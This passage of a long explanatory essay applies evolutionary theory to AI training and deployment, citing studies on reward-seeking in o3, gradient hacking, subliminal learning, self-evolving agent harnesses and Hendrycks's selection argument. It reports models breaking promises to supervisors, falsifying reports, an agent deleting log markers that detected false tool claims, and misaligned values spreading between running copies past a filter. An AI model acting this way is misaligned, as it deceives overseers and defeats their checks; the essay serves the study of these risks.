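Suppose each logit changes at the rate uᵢ − ū, its action's advantage over the average. The advantages average to zero, so the sum disappears, leaving the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) builds a learning algorithm on this fact.

Most reinforcement learning uses some form of policy gradient, which changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. What counts as fastest depends on how one measures the size of a change. The natural policy gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change, and it leads to the replicator equation when each action has its own logit. The plain gradient measures it by how much the logits themselves change. Each logit then moves at the rate pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), with an extra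 factor of pᵢ, and the probabilities follow

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ(uᵢ − ū) − Σⱼpⱼ²(uⱼ − ū))

Take two actions that pay 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the better one. The replicator equation gives a growth rate of p(1 − p), and the plain gradient gives 2p²(1 − p)². When the better action has a probability of 1%, the rates are about 0.0099 and 0.0002, so the plain gradient is about fifty times slower. The gap is far wider for rarer actions, as the time each method needs to reach 50% shows:

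| Starting probability of the better action | Replicator equation | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | about 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

Hennes and colleagues showed the effect in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The learner also had a third action that always lost. By the time the opponent switched, the plain-gradient learner had almost stopped choosing tails, so it was slow to return to tails. Its losses relative to always choosing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game. With an algorithm equivalent to the round-by-round replicator equation, these losses stayed constant regardless of the game's length.

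Under a plain gradient, behavior that is already common is hard to displace. If a model has settled into doing a task honestly and rarely cheats, cheating spreads slowly even when it earns more reward. Cheating is just as hard to displace once it has become the habit.

### What has to appear first

Under both equations, an action with a probability of zero stays at zero. Softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, but reinforcement learning usually updates the model based on what it does. If an action has a probability of one in a billion, the chance that it turns up at least once in a million attempts is about one in a thousand. Until it turns up, the reward it would have earned has no effect. Training therefore cannot reinforce an influence-seeking pattern until the model has done something that the pattern produces, or something closely related.

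Rewarding one action can also affect related actions, because a network uses the same weights for many of them. A model rewarded for finding a shortcut through one test may become more likely to look for shortcuts in others, including some it has never tried. These spillovers produce new variants, as paraphrasing did in the shared memory. A language model also starts with many patterns, because it has already learned from text in which people flatter their bosses, cheat in exams and plot against one another.

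Further training doesn't necessarily remove such patterns. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a disposition to behave differently under oversight survived reinforcement learning and grew stronger, although the reward did not require it.

### Circles that compete inside a network

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, watched patterns compete inside small networks. They trained the networks to add on a clock with p hours, where the count starts again at zero. If p is 59, then 30 + 40 makes 11. Networks learn to do this by arranging the numbers in circles. Circle k places the number t at the point

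(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

so each value of k puts the numbers in a different order around the circle. With 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles. A network starts with random weights, which contain a faint trace of every circle, and the team measured the strength of each trace. By the end of training, only three to five circles were left, and the others had shrunk almost to nothing.

The team drew ten random sets of starting positions for the numbers and trained 50 networks from each. The stronger a circle was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. The link was causal, because a circle survived nearly every time when the team made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. Circles that shrank least in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier using both measures predicted which circles survived with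 83.8% accuracy.

Ding and colleagues used "fitness" for both a circle's initial strength and how it changes in the first few steps. The early change is closer to what biologists mean by fitness. Initial strength is more like a head start, since starting with a thousand copies instead of ten does not make a note fitter.

The circles competed because the network could not keep them all. Networks with more dimensions for representing each number kept more circles. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. When the team turned weight decay off, every circle survived, but the network failed on problems it had not seen. The surviving circles also depended on one another. A network cut down to one circle could not do the addition. With two circles it still made large errors, and with three it made almost none.

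The team then tried to describe the competition with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. The equations fitted almost perfectly from one moment to the next, but only because they had so many adjustable numbers, and when the team used them to predict a whole training run, the errors piled up. A simpler equation worked better:

dx/dt = Ax + b

Here x lists the strengths of the circles, A records how much each one helps or hinders the others, and b is a list of constants. Unlike in the replicator equation, a circle's growth need not be proportional to its own strength, so a circle that has vanished can come back. Similarly, when the team started all but two circles at almost zero, one of the others sometimes recovered.

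Patterns inside a network can compete for limited room. These patterns won because they had a head start and were useful for addition. The team studied only this task.

### An outer loop that copies successful learners

A few years earlier, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had asked in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* what happens when training also copies whole learners. They were interested in systems that change their own future data. Suppose a news recommender is scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. Its designers want it to raise its score only by learning to predict better, but it can also do so by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

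One of their tests was a prisoner's dilemma that each learner played against its own past. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by half a point and raised the next round's by one point. Every round also deducted half a point, whatever the learner did. The learner adjusted itself using only the current round's reward, so it should have learned to defect, and with the basic algorithm it almost always did.

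The team then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as learning speed. The rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often cooperated.

The reason is that a learner that cooperates with probability q earns, on average,

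q − q/2 − 1/2 = (q − 1)/2

points per round. This rises with q, from −1/2 for a learner that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates. Each learner's own adjustments pushed it towards defecting, but the outer loop kept copying those that happened to cooperate more. Cooperation spread further when the copying was more frequent or the population was larger.

Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this by giving each learner its own copy of the game and moving every learner to a different copy after each round. The point a learner earned by cooperating then went to the next learner to play that copy. Cooperation fell to nearly its level without the outer loop, though it still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent copying.

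They also simulated a news recommender, in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and readers drifted away if they disliked what they saw. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests also changed more. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Making the recommenders swap places did not help much here.

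Cooperation also arose without copying. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs with no outer loop. Because it usually repeated its last action, it had usually also cooperated on the move before, and the point it received for that earlier move made cooperating again look worthwhile. A learner can therefore pick up a habit that shapes its own future data even if nobody has selected learners for that habit.

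### Reward-seeking in a large training run

Both experiments used tiny learners that could not reason about their own training, as large language models can. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a long run of reinforcement learning makes a large language model care more about its grader. The study used four stages of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

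A reward-seeking model and one that does what its users want behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the team changed what the models believed by training one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write the code they believe the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents had to give the grader and users different preferences because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

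The team tested whether o3 favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later stages of o3 favored the grader more strongly over all three. Their choices among the other three changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

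A further experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. At the late stage, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. At the early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. The team found the same pattern in a second task that pressured the model to falsify a report.

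Some evidence also comes from inside a network. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Fable 5 reasons about graders without putting this into words, and does so more as training goes on. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Together, these findings come close to directly showing a pattern gaining control over what a model does.

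These findings fit the behavioural selection model, but they do not show that selection caused the increase. In the shared memory, a wording could become more common because assistants copied it or because they kept inventing it. Similarly, training may have reinforced reward-seeking that was already there, or it may have made o3 capable enough to think of reward-seeking more often. Højmark and colleagues consider both likely. The findings also do not show why the model followed the grader. Their measure counts both a model that cares about reward for its own sake and one that uses reward to protect some other goal, as Christiano's influence-seekers would.

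Their explanation of why reward-seeking is hard to remove resembles his argument about filters. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets full reward, so training does not penalise its reward-seeking. If developers catch the model misbehaving and train against that, it may learn only that this particular test rewards good behaviour.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

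An objection to describing training as competition inside a model is that gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a single network. For every weight, it calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease would improve the score, then changes all the weights at once. This process involves no population, no copying and no elimination.

For actions, the objection fails. The replicator equation doesn't need births or deaths, as Taylor and Jonker had already pointed out, and Börgers and Sarin derived it for a single learner. For a network's weights, the relation is less direct. Suppose the notes in the shared memory vary slightly in some trait z, such as length, and copying is faithful. If all the lengths are close to the average, fitness is nearly a straight line over that range, with slope w′. The covariance of fitness with length is then the slope times the variance, and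 the Price equation becomes

Δz̄ ≈ Var(z)·w′/w̄

As in a gradient method, the average length moves up the slope of fitness, and the variance sets the size of the step. Buckman noted in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, evolution becomes gradient descent in the limit, and that calculating the slope directly is vastly more efficient than waiting for natural selection to find it. The essay *genes did misalignment first*, by an evolutionary biologist, refers to Oly Sourbut's conditions for this equivalence.

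But this result shows that a population with little variation moves like a gradient method, not that a network contains a population. Gradient descent needs no variants because it calculates the slope from the current network.

Unlike a program in Tierra, which could write itself into free memory, a pattern inside a network has no means of writing itself into other weights. The "keep" line spread through the company's file without doing anything for the invoices, but gradient descent strengthens a pattern only as far as it improves the score, and weight decay tends to wear away a pattern that contributes nothing. This rules out the simplest kind of selfish replicator, which spreads only because it is good at getting copied.

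Patterns inside a model can gain influence during training by improving the score. Reward-seeking does this, and Christiano's influence-seekers would too. A pattern that affects what the model does during training also affects which behavior can be reinforced. Krueger's cooperating learners changed their later rewards in this way by accident. A model that understood its training might deliberately behave in ways that steer how training changes it, which AI safety researchers call gradient hacking.

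*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection, because people decide what counts as success. Breeders may not get what they want, since they can select only for what they can see. But if unwanted patterns can persist only by scoring well, developers have some control over them by choosing what to score.

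### Counting the ways to go wrong

Christiano was worried partly because more goals lead to influence-seeking than to the intended behaviour. Joe Carlsmith, another AI safety researcher, developed this into an argument that training may well produce schemers, because a schemer can score well with almost any goal, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this reasoning in 2024 in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

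They first showed that the same reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost all the functions that give the right answers to those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others. If counting functions were a reliable guide, the network would have memorised its examples and failed on new ones, but it learned to add. Networks succeed even though bad solutions are within reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These usually lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

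Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason not to. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of one half.

This is a good reply to counting alone. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of such arguments, which requires that there be no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Addition did not meet this condition, because training strongly favours solutions that carry over to new examples. Belrose and Pope think training is also biased against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that nobody can stop it.

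Their reply is weaker against the main step in Christiano's argument, which is that influence-seekers would score well. A network that memorises its examples scores no better in training than one that learns to add, but a reward-seeker scores better than an honest model whenever the grader makes a mistake. That difference in score favours reward-seekers, and the argument for it doesn't depend on counting possible goals.

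Belrose and Pope also doubted that an AI has goals apart from its behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had asked how evolution could produce frogs that aim at flies, and not at small black dots, when snapping at either catches the same flies. They answered that evolution and training only need to produce the right behaviour in the situations likely to come up, and that there is no further fact about what the frog is aiming at.

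But the measurements of o3 don't depend on any such further fact. Højmark and colleagues did the equivalent of releasing black pellets in front of the frog by making what the grader would reward differ from what the developers wanted, then recorded what the model did.

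## How traits pass from one deployed AI system to another

A pattern inside a neural network can't write itself into another network's weights, but people copy whole networks all the time. They also give AI systems text, training data and code that other AI systems produced. Any of these routes can supply the heredity that selection needs, but they differ in how accurately and quickly they carry a trait, and in who can stop the transfer.

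### Model families

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Somebody else can then fine-tune the new model. The website Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of such models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the family trees of the 1.86 million models there. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations.

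A comparison of models by the labels on their pages, such as licence, language and task, showed that members of a family had more in common than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random copying errors would not produce. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two. If the changes are random, each child shares eight traits with its parent but only about six with a sibling. If every developer changes the same two traits in the same way, each child still shares eight with its parent but all ten with its siblings.

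Changes between parent and child models on Hugging Face tended to go in the same direction. The task label changed in 23% of cases and the licence in 15%, usually from a more restrictive licence to a more permissive one. Child models listed fewer languages than their parents, and their documentation was about half as long.

Laufer and colleagues suggested that models evolve under pressure from the market or from developers' habits. But in the Price equation, a difference between a parent and its child counts as transmission, not selection. Licences could become more permissive through such differences even if models with permissive licences had no more descendants than the rest. Detecting selection would require counting descendants. The ten largest families also grew along S-shaped curves, but many things that don't evolve grow that way too.

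*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same records to track a single trait, the ability to work with images as well as text. Of the models fine-tuned from a vision-language model, 65.9% were themselves labeled vision-language, compared with only 0.2% of those fine-tuned from a text model. The trait is strongly inherited, but far from perfectly. If a third of the children lose a trait, models with the trait need about one and a half times as many children as other models to keep their share, which is an example of the error threshold described earlier.

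Chance also affects which traits spread. One vision-language model was the parent in 28% of the cases where both parent and child had the label. When developers reuse one model so heavily, all its traits spread, including any unrelated to its popularity.

Developers can also merge two or more models by combining their weights, so the resulting model has more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues compared merging to sexual reproduction and found it much rarer than fine-tuning. In 11,594 merges, Cebrian counted only 12 in which a text model gained vision.

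Both studies relied on labels, which reveal little about behaviour. A fine-tuned model might keep or lose its parent's habit of flattering users whether or not the labels on its page change.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies, and legal terms seem to have limited effect. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. But when a model derived directly from a Gemma model had a different licence from its parent, the new licence was most often a standard one without that requirement. A company that keeps its weights private has much more control, since it decides which models have descendants.

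### When model lineages count as a population

These family trees show inheritance and variation, but Darwinian evolution also requires that successful models have more descendants. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, set out what would have to be true. He treats a whole trained model as the organism. Training is how it grows up, and it reproduces when developers fine-tune it, train a new model to imitate it, or build the next generation from it. Such models form a Darwinian population if

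- descendants inherit much of their parents' weights, design, data or training methods
- lineages differ, as a result, in which features of the world they can tell apart
- developers are more likely to copy or build on a lineage the better it does in use
- how well it does depends on the performance of the whole model.

Biologists' equations for selection and mutation apply under a few further assumptions, including that a model's fitness doesn't depend on which other models are around and that the tasks people use models for stay roughly the same over the period.

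Dalla Riva finds these conditions more plausible in the laboratory than in the market, and does not claim that commercial models meet them. In the laboratory, he bred populations of very small language models and measured weak but persistent selection towards lower error. In the market, a model's success depends on its rivals, and developers can change their aims between generations. He regards borrowing between developers as less of a problem, because it speeds up the search without changing where it leads.

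### Traits hidden in training data

A model can also pass on a trait without passing on any weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without mentioning cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

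A developer who checked these lists for mentions of cats would find none. But Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model, the model from which both started. One proposed explanation is that raising the probability of one word in a network also raises the probabilities of unrelated words and numbers, because they use the same weights. These accidental links would differ between base models, which would explain why the teacher and student need to share one. Another team found that the trait passes through the places in the lists where the teacher's choice of number differs from the student's. The effect disappeared when the student's training skipped those places.

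Nief and colleagues tested how robust the effect is in models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues had fine-tuned such models with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are matrices much smaller than W₀, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. In one experiment, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. Before fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. Afterwards the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights directly instead of using LoRA.

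The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves half the time did so with the prompt used in its training, which identified it as Qwen, a model made by Alibaba Cloud. With no system prompt, the figure fell to 13%. Another student, trained with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves 98% of the time with that prompt and less than 1% of the time with the Qwen prompt.

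Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel for traits. Their evidence is good for models with public weights but less clear for commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. In either case, this route is slow because each transfer needs a training run, and developers can block it by using a different base model. These experiments also covered only one step, from teacher to student, but a trait must survive many steps for selection to build on it.

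### Text that passes through many models

Models pass text to one another much more often than they train on one another's data. One model may summarise a report, another answer an email about the summary, and a third file the answer. Each step can take only seconds. A trait of the first text is more likely to reach the last if the models copy it than if they rewrite it to suit their own habits.

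Researchers can test how traits pass between models with a transmission chain, in which one model rewrites a text, a second rewrites the result, and so on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez and colleagues ran these chains and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. These properties often moved towards particular values, which the team called attractors. This tendency was stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

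A simple calculation shows how quickly such a pull can erase a trait. Let z be the trait's value, for instance how positive a text is, and suppose each rewrite moves it a fraction b of the way towards the attractor a:

new z = z + b(a − z)

If two texts start out differing by D and each rewrite removes a fraction b of the difference, D(1 − b)ᵗ remains after t rewrites. After ten rewrites, about 11% of the difference is left if b is 20%, and about 90% if b is 1%. In the first case the texts end up alike because, as with fires, conditions at each step matter more than ancestry. A researcher who starts every chain from the same text can't tell these cases apart, since the texts may agree at the end either way.

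Some traits of a text can survive repeated rewriting while others are lost. Ten rewrites might turn an angry complaint into a polite one but leave the order number unchanged. Selection could then act on the order number but would have little effect on the tone, because little of the original tone is passed on.

Inside a company, whoever decides what the models read can break the chain. On the public internet, nobody has that control.

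### Agents that rewrite themselves

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it carry out tasks, which developers call the harness. The harness includes the model's instructions, tools and stored memories, and the program that controls what happens next. Changing the harness can change the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

Developers make these changes to most agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving if it changes itself to improve its performance, decides when and what to change, and keeps the changes beyond the current session. Resetting an ordinary agent removes a bad instruction from one session, but a self-evolving agent may already have saved it as a memory, built it into a tool or trained it into its weights. A memory is easy to delete if someone finds it. Removing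 one lesson from the weights is much harder, and restoring an older copy also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

DarwinX, a system from the software company Salesforce, shows how such changes can accumulate. The language model stays fixed while the harness evolves. According to Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, one cycle works like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier harnesses, usually the one whose line of descent has improved the most.
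2. It looks at evidence about a task that the parent fails or solves only sometimes, such as a record of a failed attempt or another system's solution.
3. A language model proposes a small addition to the harness, which might be an instruction, a tool or some code.
4. The system runs the new harness on a set of tasks several times and compares its success rates with the parent's.
5. If the result is good enough, the new harness takes a stricter test. If it passes, it can become a parent.
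6. The archive keeps every harness tested, and the system can merge harnesses that solve different tasks.

To pass the rule in the fifth step, a harness must meet two conditions. The changes in its success rates across all tasks must add up to more than zero, and the losses alone must add up to no more than a limit δ. Suppose a harness goes from 100% to 80% on one task, from 60% to 80% on a second and from 0% to 40% on a third. The total change is +0.4 and the losses are 0.2, so it passes if δ is 0.3 but fails if δ is 0.1.

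A harness that evolved this way solved 83.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computing tasks. That was 7.7 percentage points more than the original harness solved with the same model. Each child starts with an exact copy of its parent's files, so there is no error threshold, and the proposed edits supply the variation. This process is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because people chose the tests that determine the winners. Zhang and colleagues, however, say they mean natural selection literally, because nobody picks the winners by hand.

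The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code, but it changes one parent at a time and does not merge lineages. In newer systems, traits can pass between agents that are not parent and child. Yan, Hou and colleagues (*The View from Nowhere*, 2026) noticed that in one run of a previous method, the population as a whole could solve nine more of 60 programming tasks than its best member. They therefore had a language model compare the records of all the variants that had tried a task and use the comparison to improve one of those variants.

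Of the 17 variants with records for one task, six had solved it, ten had submitted nothing, and one had changed only the tests. Comparing the records revealed a flaw in the harness, which could end a job without checking that there was anything to submit. The next child included a check. With this method, the best agent solved 72.1% of a set of 200 software-repair tasks, 3.2 percentage points more than with the previous method. A failed variant can also affect later ones through its records, even after the variant itself is deleted.

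Self-evolving agents can also become less safe without anyone attacking them. Lin and colleagues credit Shao and colleagues with the first experimental evidence that agents can develop unsafe behaviour just by accumulating experience. The DarwinX rule, which protects only what the tests measure, suggests one way this could happen. If an edit makes an agent faster but less likely to ask permission before deleting files, and no test covers deletion, the measured losses add up to zero and the edit stays. Hintze's models lost parts of a stored story for a similar reason.

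Deliberate attacks can also persist. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, a framework for agents that revise themselves as they work, and all 40 persisted even though Hermes includes a security scanner. They also described a ratchet, in which a dangerous tool stays in an agent's library because it is useful. Operators can interrupt these processes by reviewing changes before they take effect, but self-evolving agents are meant to spare them that work.

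### Messages between running copies

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies have the same weights, but they read different things and may come to behave differently as a result. In May 2025, Alex Mallen argued that misaligned values, meaning values the developers did not intend, could spread among running copies of a model.

Suppose one copy of an AI system, after an unusual conversation, comes to believe that agents should hide their mistakes from supervisors. The copy loses this idea when its session ends, so the idea survives only if other copies have already adopted it. If each copy with the idea messages twenty others before its session ends and persuades 6% of them, it leaves 1.2 converts on average, and the idea tends to spread. If the operator blocks one message in five, the average falls to 0.96, and the idea eventually dies out.

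Because copies of a model have the same weights, an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade many others, and one that fails with the first few will probably fail with nearly all of them. Developers can therefore test a message on a few copies before letting it reach the rest. They can also close sessions, wipe shared files and restrict who can write to whom, provided they know which routes messages can take. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had been exchanging messages.

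Messages are the fastest of these routes and probably the least reliable. One copy has to put a value into words and another has to act on them, and the value can be lost or changed at either step, whereas fine-tuning starts with an exact copy of every weight.

### When variation has a direction

In Tierra, mutations were random, and most did nothing useful. But developers who fine-tune a model usually have a purpose in mind, and a language model that edits a harness does so with a description of what went wrong in its input. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much difference it makes when changes are directed in this way rather than random.

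In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions. Each generation, one action succeeds and the other fails for everybody, and only those who chose the successful one have offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members choose it. Putting everyone on the likelier action would wipe out the lineage the first time that action failed. If a share f choose the first action instead, the growth lost per generation is

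p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which is close to zero when f is near p and grows roughly with the square of the gap.

Lo and Zhao then let p change from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behaviour, and everyone else still follows the old one. They compared three ways for the population to adapt:

- **Darwinian.** Behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the rare lineage has to outgrow the common one.
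- **Lamarckian.** Individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, an idea associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The common lineage closes 10% of its remaining gap each generation.
- **Agent-directed.** Before learning, the common lineage also tries out one or more new variants, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. It keeps the best.

Cutting the lost growth to 1% of its starting value took an average of 145 generations with Darwinian evolution and 22 with Lamarckian evolution. Agent-directed evolution took an average of 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten.

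The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Learning and search always move towards the right answer, whereas the Darwinian population gets no mutations, and most of its time passes while one individual in 10,000 multiplies. If learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation, selection would be faster in the long run. Still, the model isolates a real advantage of learning over selection, since a learner can move towards a variant that nobody has yet.

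Lo and Zhao also considered an agent whose evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. The agent approaches that behaviour exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and its score improves throughout. Trying more variants only gets it to the wrong behaviour sooner.

Selection can correct the mistake later, because the lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster, but it corrects small errors most slowly. Suppose the best value is 60% and the evaluator's target is 50%. By the formula above, when the agent learns to move from 40% to 50%, its lineage's growth disadvantage falls from about 0.081 to 0.020 per generation. A correct lineage that starts at one in 10,000 then needs about 450 generations to catch up with the agent's, instead of about 115 if the agent had stayed at 40%. The correction also requires that some lineage still has the right behaviour, and that survival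 depends on real results instead of the evaluator's score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives an example of a wrong aim. Researchers wanted to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and they detected such claims with markers in the agents' logs. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. Random mutation could also have deleted them, just as it produced the Avida programs that passed Ofria's test, but an editor that can read the code is likely to find the deletion much sooner.

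Directed variation also gives the manager of the shared memory a second possible explanation for the wording that got past her filter. It may have been a chance paraphrase, but an assistant that knew about the filter and wanted the note to survive could have written "do not lose this" on the first day. The file would look much the same to her either way, though only the assistant that knew about the filter would have been trying to get round it.

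## Who or what does the selecting once AI systems are deployed

The manager of the shared memory looked after one file and could decide what went into it. Nobody has that much control over AI systems in general. Developers choose which models to build on, companies choose which to pay for, and users choose which to keep using. Some copying also happens without anyone choosing it, as when assistants repeat one another's notes. Whether selection makes deployed AI systems more useful to people or more dangerous depends on who controls the copying and how much they know about what they copy.

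### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will tend to make the most influential AI systems selfish, even if nobody sets out to build selfish ones. The argument runs:

1. AI systems vary. Hendrycks expects many systems rather than a single dominant one, because armies, companies and households want different things.
2. Their traits carry over. Developers customise earlier models, imitate successful ones and reuse designs and training data, so even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors.
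3. Some spread more than others, because people copy what is accurate, cheap or adaptable, or what merely seems useful.
4. Competition leads people to hand over decisions. A company that has not had to correct its AI for months stops checking it, and companies that keep checking fall behind.
5. As people withdraw, natural selection increasingly decides which systems spread, and natural selection tends to favour selfishness.
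6. The most influential AI systems will therefore be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones, because the others will outcompete those.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, which are easy to accept. But Hendrycks counts the second condition as met if each generation resembles the last at all. The later steps require more resemblance than that, because a trait will disappear if copying loses it faster than selection multiplies it.

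The fifth step depends on what "selfish" means. A male lion often kills cubs that another male fathered, after which their mother is ready to mate again. The lion doesn't plan to spread its genes. Hendrycks likewise calls AI systems selfish if they spread their own information at others' expense, whatever they intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls any trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. This definition is so broad that the electronic calculator, which spread by replacing clerks, nearly meets it. Selection could favour a lot of this kind of selfishness without producing anything that deceives people or seeks power.

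Hendrycks has a separate argument for deception and power-seeking. Compare an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more. If A is the set of actions open to the strict agent, B is the larger set open to the loose one, and u measures success at the task, then

max u over B ≥ max u over A

The loose agent may rarely break the law, but it does better when breaking the law would help and nobody would notice.

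How well it spreads depends on how often people do notice. Suppose the loose agent would leave 5% more copies a month than the strict one, but people catch and scrap a fraction c of its copies each month. It gains on the strict agent only if

1.05(1 − c) > 1

which means that c must be below about 4.8%. Hendrycks expects oversight to weaken as people come to trust their systems, which would lower c. He accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition that drives all this, though he calls such coordination unprecedented.

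### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He first shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding also meets, and then predicts the traits that blind selection produces in the wild. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because he considers it of little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution happens under either kind of selection, but they think the kind of selection determines whether the results are selfish.

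Godfrey-Smith's framework places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately they copy and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Populations range from textbook cases of Darwinian evolution to ones that barely qualify. AI development is some way from the textbook cases because developers borrow from rivals, which tangles lines of descent. They also make large changes at once, with some idea of what each change will do.

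Most importantly, people choose which systems to copy. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have used such control to make many breeds meek and obedient, and when a dog attacks humans, people often kill it or prevent it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat AI systems that seem deceitful or power-hungry in much the same way. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicted that systems even slightly better at serving us would multiply.

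They acknowledge that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that selects the deadliest AI systems has complete control over their reproduction.

Breeders have foresight, so they can remove one individual because of what another did. Nature can't do this. An antibiotic, for example, kills a bacterium only if it affects that bacterium directly. Suppose 1,000 companies use the loose agent and each has a 0.1% chance of catching it in any month. Each copy faces almost no risk, but the chance that at least one company catches it is about 63% a month. If that company warns the others and they all drop the agent, the whole line ends. Domestication can still fail, since the company may keep quiet about the discovery or its competitors may decide that the risk is worth the 5%.

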